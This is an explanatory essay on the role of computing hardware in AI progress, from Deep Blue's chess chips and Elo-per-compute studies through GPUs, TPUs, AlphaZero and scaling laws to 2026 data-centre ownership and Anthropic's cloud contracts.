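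Very little of this power was available for anything but chess. Moravec rates the general-purpose part at about 1,000 MIPS, which seems low for 30 processors running at 120 MHz or more. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* lists 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second, which is a different measure. Even counting each of those operations as one instruction, the general-purpose part had less than 1% of the total.

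The 3 million MIPS figure is for a computer that could *imitate* the chips. A programmer who only wanted to match Deep Blue's play could leave out much of what the chips did, and might need a far slower computer.

### The price of special-purpose hardware

Each chip used only about one watt, but Hsu compares one running at full speed to a supercomputer with 100,000 MIPS. A good personal computer in 1997 had a little over 100 MIPS. Moravec's rule of thumb is that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of a specialised one, but the advantage here was much larger.

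Special hardware also let chess machines use more knowledge of the game. In an ordinary program, each feature the evaluation function checks takes time away from searching. A chip can check many features at once, so Deep Blue's designers could include over 8,000 without reducing the time for search.

However, they had to choose the features in advance. Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine, could not recognise when the two sides had bishops on opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. Its programmers added a software patch, but it slowed the whole system and caused errors where the hardware and software met. The Deep Blue chip took three years to design. The first chips arrived in September 1995 and had faults that required a new version before the match in February 1996. Hyatt thought new ideas were far easier to try in software, because changing a finished chip is a major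 expense.

The 1996 match was a good test of how far speed could go without enough chess knowledge. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Before the 1997 rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function. Hsu ranked speed second to chess knowledge. He thought more software work could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team chose to spend the time improving the machine's chess. The team also made the weights of the evaluation function's features adjustable in software, and changed some of them between games in the rematch.

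Hsu knew of a supercomputer of the same type as Deep Blue's with over 4,000 processors, and wrote that enough money would have paid for a chess machine more than 100 times as fast as Deep Blue. Deep Blue won without that extra speed, so its success can't have depended on using the largest machine IBM could build.

Moravec and Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on his paper alongside Hanson, disagreed about how long such an advantage lasts. Clemmensen thought Deep Blue was partly an exception to the rule that general-purpose computers soon catch up. He suggested copying its design with programmable chips, which engineers can rewire for a new task. He guessed that 256 of these, at $20 each, would make a high-end desktop as powerful as Deep Blue without restricting it to chess. Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware could be fleeting, and gave the example of modems,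 whose work ordinary processors had recently become fast enough to do in software.

### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure what computing power contributed to chess and several other fields. They collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. For the years up to 2006, they used games against people. After that, when the best programs were clearly superhuman, they used results from the World Computer Chess Championship. They measured computing power in positions per second and strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

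One study found that ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, enough to score about 80% against the weaker program. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. Deep Blue's designers had planned their hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

The study also covers two fields that bought large machines for practical reasons. In *The big freeze*, Moravec wrote that the high return on petroleum exploration justified using the largest computers. Thompson and colleagues support this with their finding that four of the largest oil companies each had a supercomputer more powerful than the one NOAA, the US weather agency, used to forecast for the whole country. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. After adjusting for the growing difficulty of finding oil, they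 found that a tenfold increase in BP's computing power was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in the success rate of exploratory offshore wells.

That number is doubtful. Their model also implies that drilling with a fixed amount of computing got harder by 14 percentage points every year. Over 21 years that would be nearly 300 points, and a success rate can't fall by more than 100. Both trends are steep and run in opposite directions, so small errors in one would produce large errors in the other. The result also covers only BP, because the data for two of the other companies were too sparse and Chevron's looked unreliable.

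Weather forecasting has improved more steadily with computing power. NOAA's computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power went with an improvement of about a third of a degree. Computing power accounted for 73% to 94% of the variation in forecast error, depending on how many days ahead the forecast was.

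These percentages may overstate how much of the improvement computing power caused. Computers got faster over these decades, but programmers also found better algorithms and weather agencies got better data. When all three improve together, a statistical model that includes only computing power will overestimate its effect, because the estimate will include gains from algorithms and data.

Thompson and colleagues checked for this by comparing changes from one observation to the next, which removes the shared upward trend. The effect in chess fell from 242 Elo points to 93, a very imprecise estimate, and computing power accounted for only 3% of the variation in the changes. In oil the effect halved, and in weather it remained statistically significant only for the three-day forecast. They point out that this is a harsh test because it assumes a faster computer helps immediately, when programmers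 may need years to make full use of it.

The main evidence offered for the claim that computing power caused the progress comes from experiments in the fields themselves. NOAA, for example, can give a forecast two hours of computing time instead of one and see whether it improves. Such experiments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't measure how much of the historical progress it explains.

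Another problem in chess is that positions per second depends on software as well as hardware. Hyatt wrote in 1993 that replacing some of Cray Blitz's FORTRAN with 12,000 lines of hand-written machine-level code made the program about five times as fast on the same computer. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that speedup would be worth about 170 points, and Thompson and colleagues' method would attribute all of them to computing power.

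### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer

Running a modern program at the speed of an old computer separates the effects of software and hardware more directly. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs of its type. Hippke varied the number of positions Stockfish could search and simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and several older programs. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert the position counts into MIPS, estimating the error at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%.

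Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, could reach 70 MIPS. By Moravec's somewhat different measurements, personal computers passed 68 MIPS between 1995 and 1997. Either way, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the champion's level at least as early as Deep Blue did, if someone had known how to program it.

The experiment has some limits:

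- Hippke did not use an actual 486, and gave the program the same amount of memory at every speed, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. A later post suggests that memory makes a difference of only a few Elo points.
- Stockfish did not play Kasparov or anyone like him. Its rating comes from games between programs, and Deep Blue's 1996 match is a reminder that a strong human can prepare for a particular program's weaknesses.
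- Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones on modern computers. A programmer in 1994 could not have run nearly as many tests, so part of the improvement in software probably depended on later hardware.

The last point matters most for the question of who gets there first. Barnett likewise argues that modern AI researchers need compute to find better methods. Until computers were much faster, researchers may have been unable to find the program that would have made Deep Blue unnecessary.

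A follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good processors under $1,000 became about eight times as fast in those years. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Giving it eight times as much closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list, so better software accounted for the other 50% to 70%. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

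The eightfold increase was worth 189 Elo points, or about 210 for a tenfold increase. Games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences, so the true value may be nearer 125. Thompson and colleagues' 242 is therefore somewhat high but probably not wildly wrong. Their 88% is more doubtful. They found that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38% per year and their strength by 37.6 points per year. At 125 to 210 points per tenfold increase, computing power would explain roughly half to three-quarters of the gain in strength. This estimate is rough because extra speed was probably worth more on the slow computers of the early years.

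### How far ahead was Deep Blue?

The machines that first passed the major milestones were all among the fastest of their day. Belle was the first to play at master level, Hitech the first with a rating above 2400, Deep Thought the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game, and Deep Blue the first to beat the world champion in a match. This fits the claim that hardware decides, if we measure hardware by its speed at the task rather than by its price. Belle won the 1982 North American championship ahead of Cray Blitz, even though Cray Blitz's computer cost nearly 600 times as much. LLNL records that their game was a draw and that Belle won on a tiebreak.

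Fast hardware was a much better predictor of which program would reach a new level first than of which would win a given tournament. Cray Blitz won the world championship in 1983, when it was probably no more than half as fast as Belle, which finished in a four-way tie for sixth. In 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue lost to Fritz, a commercial program for personal computers. Such results are unsurprising, because at 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in speed, a program with twice the speed should score only about 59% against an otherwise equal opponent, and five rounds leave plenty of room for luck.

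At 3 million MIPS, Deep Blue had 30,000 times the power of a 100 MIPS personal computer. That is about 15 doublings, so if personal computers doubled in power every year, they would have caught up in about 2012.

In fact they needed less than ten years. In late 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a computer with two dual-core Intel processors, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2. It examined about 8 million positions per second, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average. Yearly doubling from 1997 would have given a personal computer about 70,000 MIPS by then, so Deep Fritz apparently won with about a fortieth of the 3 million MIPS that Moravec attributed to Deep Blue. Better search and evaluation explain much of the difference. The rest is probably because Moravec's figure was the power needed to imitate Deep Blue's chips, which programmers had no good reason to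 do.

Even a lead of nine and a half years is probably too long, because matches against world champions were rare and a program could be strong enough for years before a match showed it. In early 2003, Kasparov drew a match with Deep Junior, which also ran on ordinary processors. Hsu reports that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5–1.5 to a personal computer program in fast games, though he beat it 1.5–0.5 in slower ones. A lead of six to ten years seems about right. Hardware that was nominally 30,000 times as powerful gave a lead perhaps half as long as one would expect from the doubling time.

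Nobody tried very hard to extend this lead. Hsu thought that a newer manufacturing process would let a single chip search 30 million positions per second, possibly enough for a desktop or even a laptop to beat the world champion. But Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, during the Kasparov matches, and fell afterwards. The prestige of being first in chess was available only once, whereas oil companies kept buying larger machines because they could still find more oil with them.

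### What general AI got from the victory

Deep Blue's hardware was of little direct use to general AI, because more than 99% of its computing power was in the chess chips. Its knowledge was just as specialised. Its 8,000 features described things like pawn structure and trapped pieces, and the team adjusted them with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The work on parallel search was more widely useful, but programmers learned more from it about using large computers than about making machines intelligent.

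Moravec thought the match had also given AI evidence about how much computing power a human-level machine would need. In *Agony to ecstasy*, he notes that Deep Blue had about 3% of the 100 million MIPS that he attributed to the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and took this as support for his estimate. This was weak support even in 1998, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. Hippke's experiment makes it weaker still. If 68 MIPS are enough to play at Kasparov's level, the same reasoning implies that his brain was less than 0.0001% efficient at chess. The speed of the first machine to match a human depends heavily on how good its program is, so it is poor evidence of the brain's computing power.

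Deep Blue's approach did not carry over even to Go, another board game. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so searching every line deeply takes far more computation in Go. In 2006, nine years after Kasparov's defeat, a Go program with a new search method reached the level of an advanced amateur, but only on a small 9×9 board. Ten years later, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players on the full board. It had learned to evaluate positions instead of relying on thousands of hand-chosen features.

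## How did general-purpose learning come to get the best hardware?

Around 2009, researchers began seriously training neural networks on graphics chips made for computer games. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum on. By 2020, companies were building some of the world's largest computers to train networks that could do many unrelated tasks.

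Graphics chips (GPUs) happened to suit neural networks. A game computes the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, using much the same simple arithmetic for each, so a GPU contains many small processors that work at the same time. A layer of a neural network also needs a huge number of simple multiplications that do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor (CPU) can follow more complicated instructions, but it works through them largely in order and spends much of its time moving data to and from memory.

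In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that neural networks waited decades for suitable hardware. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but training a network with many layers on CPUs was impractical. Specialised machines of the period, such as the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation computers, were little help because they favoured logic programming. Researchers started trying GPUs in about 2004, and in 2009 a group at Stanford reported that GPUs trained some networks up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU.

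### Two graphics cards against 16,000 cores

In 2012 two projects showed how much the choice of chip and method could matter. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes one of them, a Google network with a billion connections, over ten times as many as other large networks of the time. It trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The other, AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, had 60 million weights. It trained for five or six days on two graphics cards that had cost about $500 each when new.

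Google trained a network on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without labels, and it learned features from which it could reconstruct them. One of its units came to respond to faces and could tell them from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It had learned from 1.2 million pictures that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most computer vision researchers switched to similar networks within a few years.

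Both groups also tested their networks on a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories. After further training on labelled images, Google's network chose the right category 19.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the best earlier result Le and colleagues knew of. A slightly enlarged AlexNet was right 32.6% of the time, according to the Toronto group's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The two groups may have divided the images differently for training and testing, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

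AlexNet's cards could together perform about 3 trillion operations per second. If each of Google's cores could perform 10 billion, which is a guess, the cluster was about 50 times as fast and could perform roughly 28 times as many operations over the whole run. By that estimate, AlexNet made the decisive advance with far less computing power.

The labels were probably one reason. Google's network scored 16.1% even without the unlabelled stage, which added only three percentage points. AlexNet was also a convolutional network, so it used the same weights at every position in the picture and did not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Le and colleagues chose not to share weights in this way, partly because they wanted their network to learn about more kinds of variation than changes of position.

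Method also affected results when the hardware was the same. Le and colleagues ran three older methods on 1,000 machines for three days, as they had with their own network, and the best of the three scored 72.5% on the face test, nine points below the network.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because its researchers mainly wanted to know whether a network could learn high-level features without labels, and they found that it could. AlexNet still needed fast hardware, since the same training would have been very slow on an ordinary desktop processor. But anyone could buy the cards it used, so for a short time around 2012, the hardware that neural networks needed was too cheap and common to decide which project would be first.

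Google's experiment soon no longer required a cluster as large as Google's. Hooker writes that a 2013 paper solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs, but that seems to describe only one of the machines used. The paper reports training a network with a billion connections on three machines, which would have a dozen GPUs in total. That is still a tiny system compared with Google's 16,000 cores.

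### Why Google built its own chip

Google discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centres as early as 2006. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, recall that the company decided against it because the few programs that could use such chips could run almost free on its spare CPUs. That spare capacity may also explain why the 2012 network ran on CPUs rather than on more suitable chips.

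Google changed its mind about building its own chip in 2013, when its engineers calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force the company to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. The aim was a chip that would run neural networks at a tenth of the cost of GPUs. Engineers designed, built and installed the first version, called the TPU, in 15 months. It could only run networks that had already been trained, so Google kept buying GPUs for training.

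The TPU's core is a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that work on 8-bit whole numbers. These are usually precise enough for a trained network, and multiplying them takes much less energy and chip space than multiplying the numbers used in training. The TPU ran Google's own programs on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and CPUs in the same data centres. Those GPUs were not the newest available, because Google required a form of memory protection that some newer models lacked.

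Stickel had blamed the failure of the Fifth Generation machines on the small market for a specialised processor. The TPU avoided this problem because many products used the same kind of arithmetic. By 2016 more than 100 teams at Google were using machine learning (Jouppi, 2016, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*). Unlike Deep Blue's chips, which were useless after the chess match, a chip that multiplies matrices can help with search, translation and speech.

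Few other organisations could have done the same. TOP500 (2016), which ranks supercomputers, estimated that developing even a fairly simple chip costs tens of millions of dollars. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Four years after AlexNet, the best hardware for running neural networks was no longer for sale.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, used the new chips to play Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how its AlphaGo program combined a search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggested promising moves, so the search could ignore most others. A value network estimated who was winning, so the search didn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. The networks learned first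 from human games and then from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Two months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, revealed the TPU and called it AlphaGo's "secret sauce" (Data Center Knowledge, *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers*, 2016). AlphaGo, a narrow project, had competed for a famous prize using chips that no rival could buy, much as chess programs had competed using supercomputers.

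Pichai probably gave the TPU too much credit. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui using 176 GPUs. A version on a single machine with 8 GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and the 176-GPU version won only 77% of its games against the single-machine version. These results suggest that AlphaGo's method would have put it far ahead of its competitors on hardware many laboratories could afford. TPUs may still have mattered against Lee Sedol, who was a much stronger player than Fan Hui.

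Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. This estimate is very rough because they counted every chip as 16 processors, even the TPUs, which have 65,536 multipliers each. At the TPU's maximum speed of 92 trillion operations per second, AlphaGo's 48 TPUs could perform about 4.4 quadrillion operations per second. That is 550 to 1,500 times the 3 to 8 trillion instructions per second estimated for Deep Blue, although a TPU's 8-bit operations are simpler than a CPU's instructions.

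A year later, the next version, AlphaGo Master, was stronger and needed much less hardware. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. The previous version had used twelve times as many TPUs in a match.

AlphaGo ran on TPUs, chips that Google had built for commercial AI, and Google's products used them far more than Go did. In July 2016 convolutional networks made up only 5% of the load on Google's TPUs, and AlphaGo was one of the two main examples. Simpler networks for tasks such as ranking search results made up 61%, and networks for sequences such as sentences made up 29%.

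### One method for three games

AlphaGo's successors used less human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. It plays against itself, using a search to choose moves. After each game, it adjusts the network to better predict the search's move choices and the final result. A better network improves the next searches, so the games it learns from also improve.

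The published numbers come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 16 second-generation TPUs, which could train networks as well as run them, to adjust the weights. The last column below shows the calculated time that the training games alone would have taken on four first-generation TPUs, the number AlphaZero used in its matches.

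| Game | Time to pass the earlier program | Full training time | Same games on four TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 9 hours | 1.3 years |
| Shogi | 2 hours (Elmo) | 12 hours | 1.7 years |
| Go | 30 hours (AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version) | 13 days | 45 years |

The figures for Go differ greatly between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gives 64 second-generation TPUs and only 34 hours for Go.

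A laboratory with one such machine could have run the finished program but could hardly have trained it for Go. It could have trained a chess player in a little over a year if it had known exactly what to do. But researchers usually need many attempts, and DeepMind could make each one in a day. This is much stronger evidence than AlexNet that hardware matters, because the scarce chips affected how quickly DeepMind could learn from its attempts, not just how well its program played.

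AlphaZero was a general method that produced narrow systems. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one trained on chess could not play Go. Each network also needed an exact simulator of its game to compute the result of any move and determine who had won, and few kinds of paid work have such a simulator.

### What moved the money to language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. This requires no simulator or labels, because the text already contains the right answer. Because the text can be about anything, the same network can pick up some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions. A company can train it once and sell it to customers who want different things.

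OpenAI, a laboratory founded as a non-profit in 2015, also worked on narrow goals at first. In 2018 it trained a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2, using 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. The same year, it published an analysis showing that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since AlexNet. At that rate, a laboratory needs about ten times as much compute each year to keep up, which is difficult to pay for with donations.

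In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It said it would need to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, talented staff and AI supercomputers. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that it would license some of its technology to cover its costs because building a product would change its focus.

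These statements are good evidence of what OpenAI believed, though an organisation raising money has a reason to stress how much it needs. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs and 285,000 CPU cores, which Microsoft ranked among the five most powerful in the world. Moravec had complained in the 1990s that such machines went to weapons laboratories and physicists, but Microsoft built this one for a general AI project.

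Researchers had meanwhile found a way to estimate what more compute would buy. A group at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that the errors of several kinds of network fell smoothly and predictably as the training data grew. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published similar "scaling laws" for language models. The quantity they measured was the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. They found that

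L(C) ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the compute used in training, provided that the developer chooses a suitable model size for each budget and has enough data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would improve to about 2.7, and another tenfold increase would bring it to about 2.4. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

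This is a poor return in one sense, since each 11% improvement costs ten times as much as the one before. Hooker made a similar complaint about image networks, where almost doubling the number of weights, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. Scaling laws were valuable to investors because they made the return predictable. A laboratory could train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it. It could not tell from the line which abilities a lower loss would bring, so some of the risk remained.

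OpenAI had changed its structure and taken Microsoft's money before it published the scaling laws, so the paper can't have prompted either decision. The company may have had early results, and it could already see that larger versions of its language model GPT-2 worked better than smaller ones. It seems more likely that a belief in scale brought in the first billion dollars and the measurements made later spending easier to justify.

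GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was the first clear example of what the money could buy. It had 175 billion weights, and training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations on GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided. That was over half a million times the compute used for AlexNet, whose two graphics cards would have needed about 3,000 years to do the same work, even at full speed. Hooker cites an estimate that the training alone cost more than $12 million.

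A user could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it or writing a few examples, with no further training. OpenAI began to sell access in June 2020. If a thousand companies shared the training cost equally, each would pay about $12,000, much less than most would spend developing their own narrow system. Narrow projects had once made more commercial sense, but the advantage was starting to shift to general ones.

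### Did general methods win, or methods that suited the chips?

Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually somebody does much better with a general method that can use more computation. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can do this almost without limit. They do better because computation keeps getting cheaper, while human knowledge of chess or grammar does not grow nearly as fast.

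Hooker attributes this to a hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Another is capsule networks, which were designed to correct certain weaknesses of convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because those chips are built around large matrix multiplications. Researchers may therefore have dropped them without learning how good they could be.

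Sutton and Hooker both think hardware matters a great deal, but Sutton is most concerned with how much of it there is and Hooker with what kind it is.

AlexNet fits Sutton's argument poorly, because its shared weights built in some human knowledge about pictures and it beat a network that had less of this knowledge and more compute. Sutton is right that modern vision systems keep only convolution and a few similar ideas, but in 2012 that small amount of knowledge was very useful. A single contest does not refute his claim, which is about the long run. But a race can end sooner, so a project that wants to be first may do well to use whatever knowledge helps now.

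Hooker explains AlexNet better, since AlexNet depended on chips that happened to exist. But the 2013 experiment counts against a strong form of her view. It moved Google's kind of network onto GPUs, which made it far cheaper to train. Both methods then had suitable hardware, but vision researchers still mostly chose networks like AlexNet because they worked better.

Sutton's account of chess is also too simple. He attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive search, but Hsu thought the machine's chess knowledge mattered more than its speed. AlphaZero supports Sutton's argument much better. It had no human chess knowledge beyond the rules, and in 1,000 games against Stockfish it won 155 and lost 6, even though it examined only about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million.

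Even there, the hardware was not equal. Both programs had 44 CPU cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish could not use. Based on the speeds Jouppi and colleagues give for the TPU and a server processor of the time, AlphaZero's TPUs could perform nearly 60 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Stockfish's cores. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which would reduce its advantage in total operations to about six times. Sutton could answer that being able to use so much arithmetic is what makes a method good, though Hooker could object that Google had built a chip suited to AlphaZero's method and none for Stockfish's.

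The TPU fits the idea of a lottery less well than the GPU does. Google designed it for networks that already worked, so the method determined the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point in reply to Hooker, and recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, partly to create a market for the chips. Hooker worries that chip makers mostly serve methods with proven commercial uses, which makes those methods cheaper relative to their competitors.

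Language models may be an example. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that can process all the words of a training passage at once. Transformers therefore suit GPUs much better than older recurrent networks do, which read one word after another. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that developers may now neglect other approaches, such as generating text by diffusion, because chip makers optimise their hardware for transformers. But OpenAI found in its scaling experiments that transformers made better use of long passages than recurrent networks with the same number of weights, so the chips were not the only reason transformers succeeded.

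Hooker admits that it is hard to assess what would have happened in the 2010s with different chips. If her argument is right, a project with a better method could lose to one with a worse method that runs well on GPUs. The first project might have to spend $30–80 million and two or three years developing its own chip before it could find out that its method was better.

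## How does a project get leading hardware before its rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable general models, but they rent nearly all the chips they use, mostly from larger technology companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rented abroad.

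These figures are approximate. Epoch AI works them out from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates, and converts each chip into H100 equivalents using its maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A recent TPU counts as 2.3 H100s, though it may do better or worse than that on a given task.

The ownership figures end in December 2025, and companies have bought many more chips since. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, about half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned in December 2025. Google's share has not necessarily risen, because other companies have started buying TPUs too.

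### Designing chips and building data centres

Google owns more AI compute than anyone else because it has its own chips, called TPUs, which made up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. A company with its own chip does not have to compete for Nvidia's. Amazon has done the same on a smaller scale with its Trainium chip. At the end of 2025, one Amazon site in Indiana had Trainium chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s, and Anthropic was using them.

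Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, gets only part of Google's compute. Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that pay to use Google's models. DeepMind shares the rest with products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore leaves open whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, even though Google owned about three times as much as OpenAI rented.

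A developer can also buy chips from others and put them in its own data centres. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in Memphis, where its two Colossus data centres had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Until SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its compute.

OpenAI is now trying something similar with a data centre in Georgia, which it announced in 2026. The site will use 3.2 gigawatts and should open in 2028. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that OpenAI will lead the design and financing itself, hoping to build faster and more cheaply. By comparison, all the data centres OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025 used 1.9 gigawatts and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

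Few projects could afford this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, including the servers, so the Georgia site could cost about $120 billion. OpenAI also won't be able to use the site before 2028. A project that needs more compute this year has to find an existing data centre.

### Long rental contracts

In October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public and had to disclose much of what it had promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the main cloud contracts from the November version of the filing.

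| Supplier | Signed | Period | Minimum payment | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026 | April 2026 to July 2033 | $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026 | May 2026 to April 2036 | $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | November 2026 to June 2033 | $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the machines. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the whole Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaks it, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. In return, Anthropic gets a claim on data centres that the suppliers may not have built yet. It has also arranged for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion.

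EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, based on a filing of 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Most of the total is for computing. The commitments also include leases for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The company expects this to be cheaper in the long run and to make it less dependent on cloud companies that are also its competitors.

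Besides the risk of paying for unused machines, a long contract may leave a project still paying for today's chips when a rival is renting much better ones. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* infers that the company's chips stay in use for several years.

Anthropic has more suppliers to choose from because its software can run on Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years developing a system to assign each job to a suitable chip. A project whose software runs only on Nvidia chips would have to wait for them, even if Google had spare TPUs.

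### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chip and cloud companies have also begun to invest in the developers that buy from them. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion, it will have supplied up to a quarter of the money Anthropic agreed to spend.

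AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, made a similar deal. It will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which will buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's most powerful chips for use from 2027. Nvidia and OpenAI have reportedly discussed a much larger deal for a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, which could require $500 billion of debt. Nvidia might guarantee half of that debt, and OpenAI would buy Nvidia's chips.

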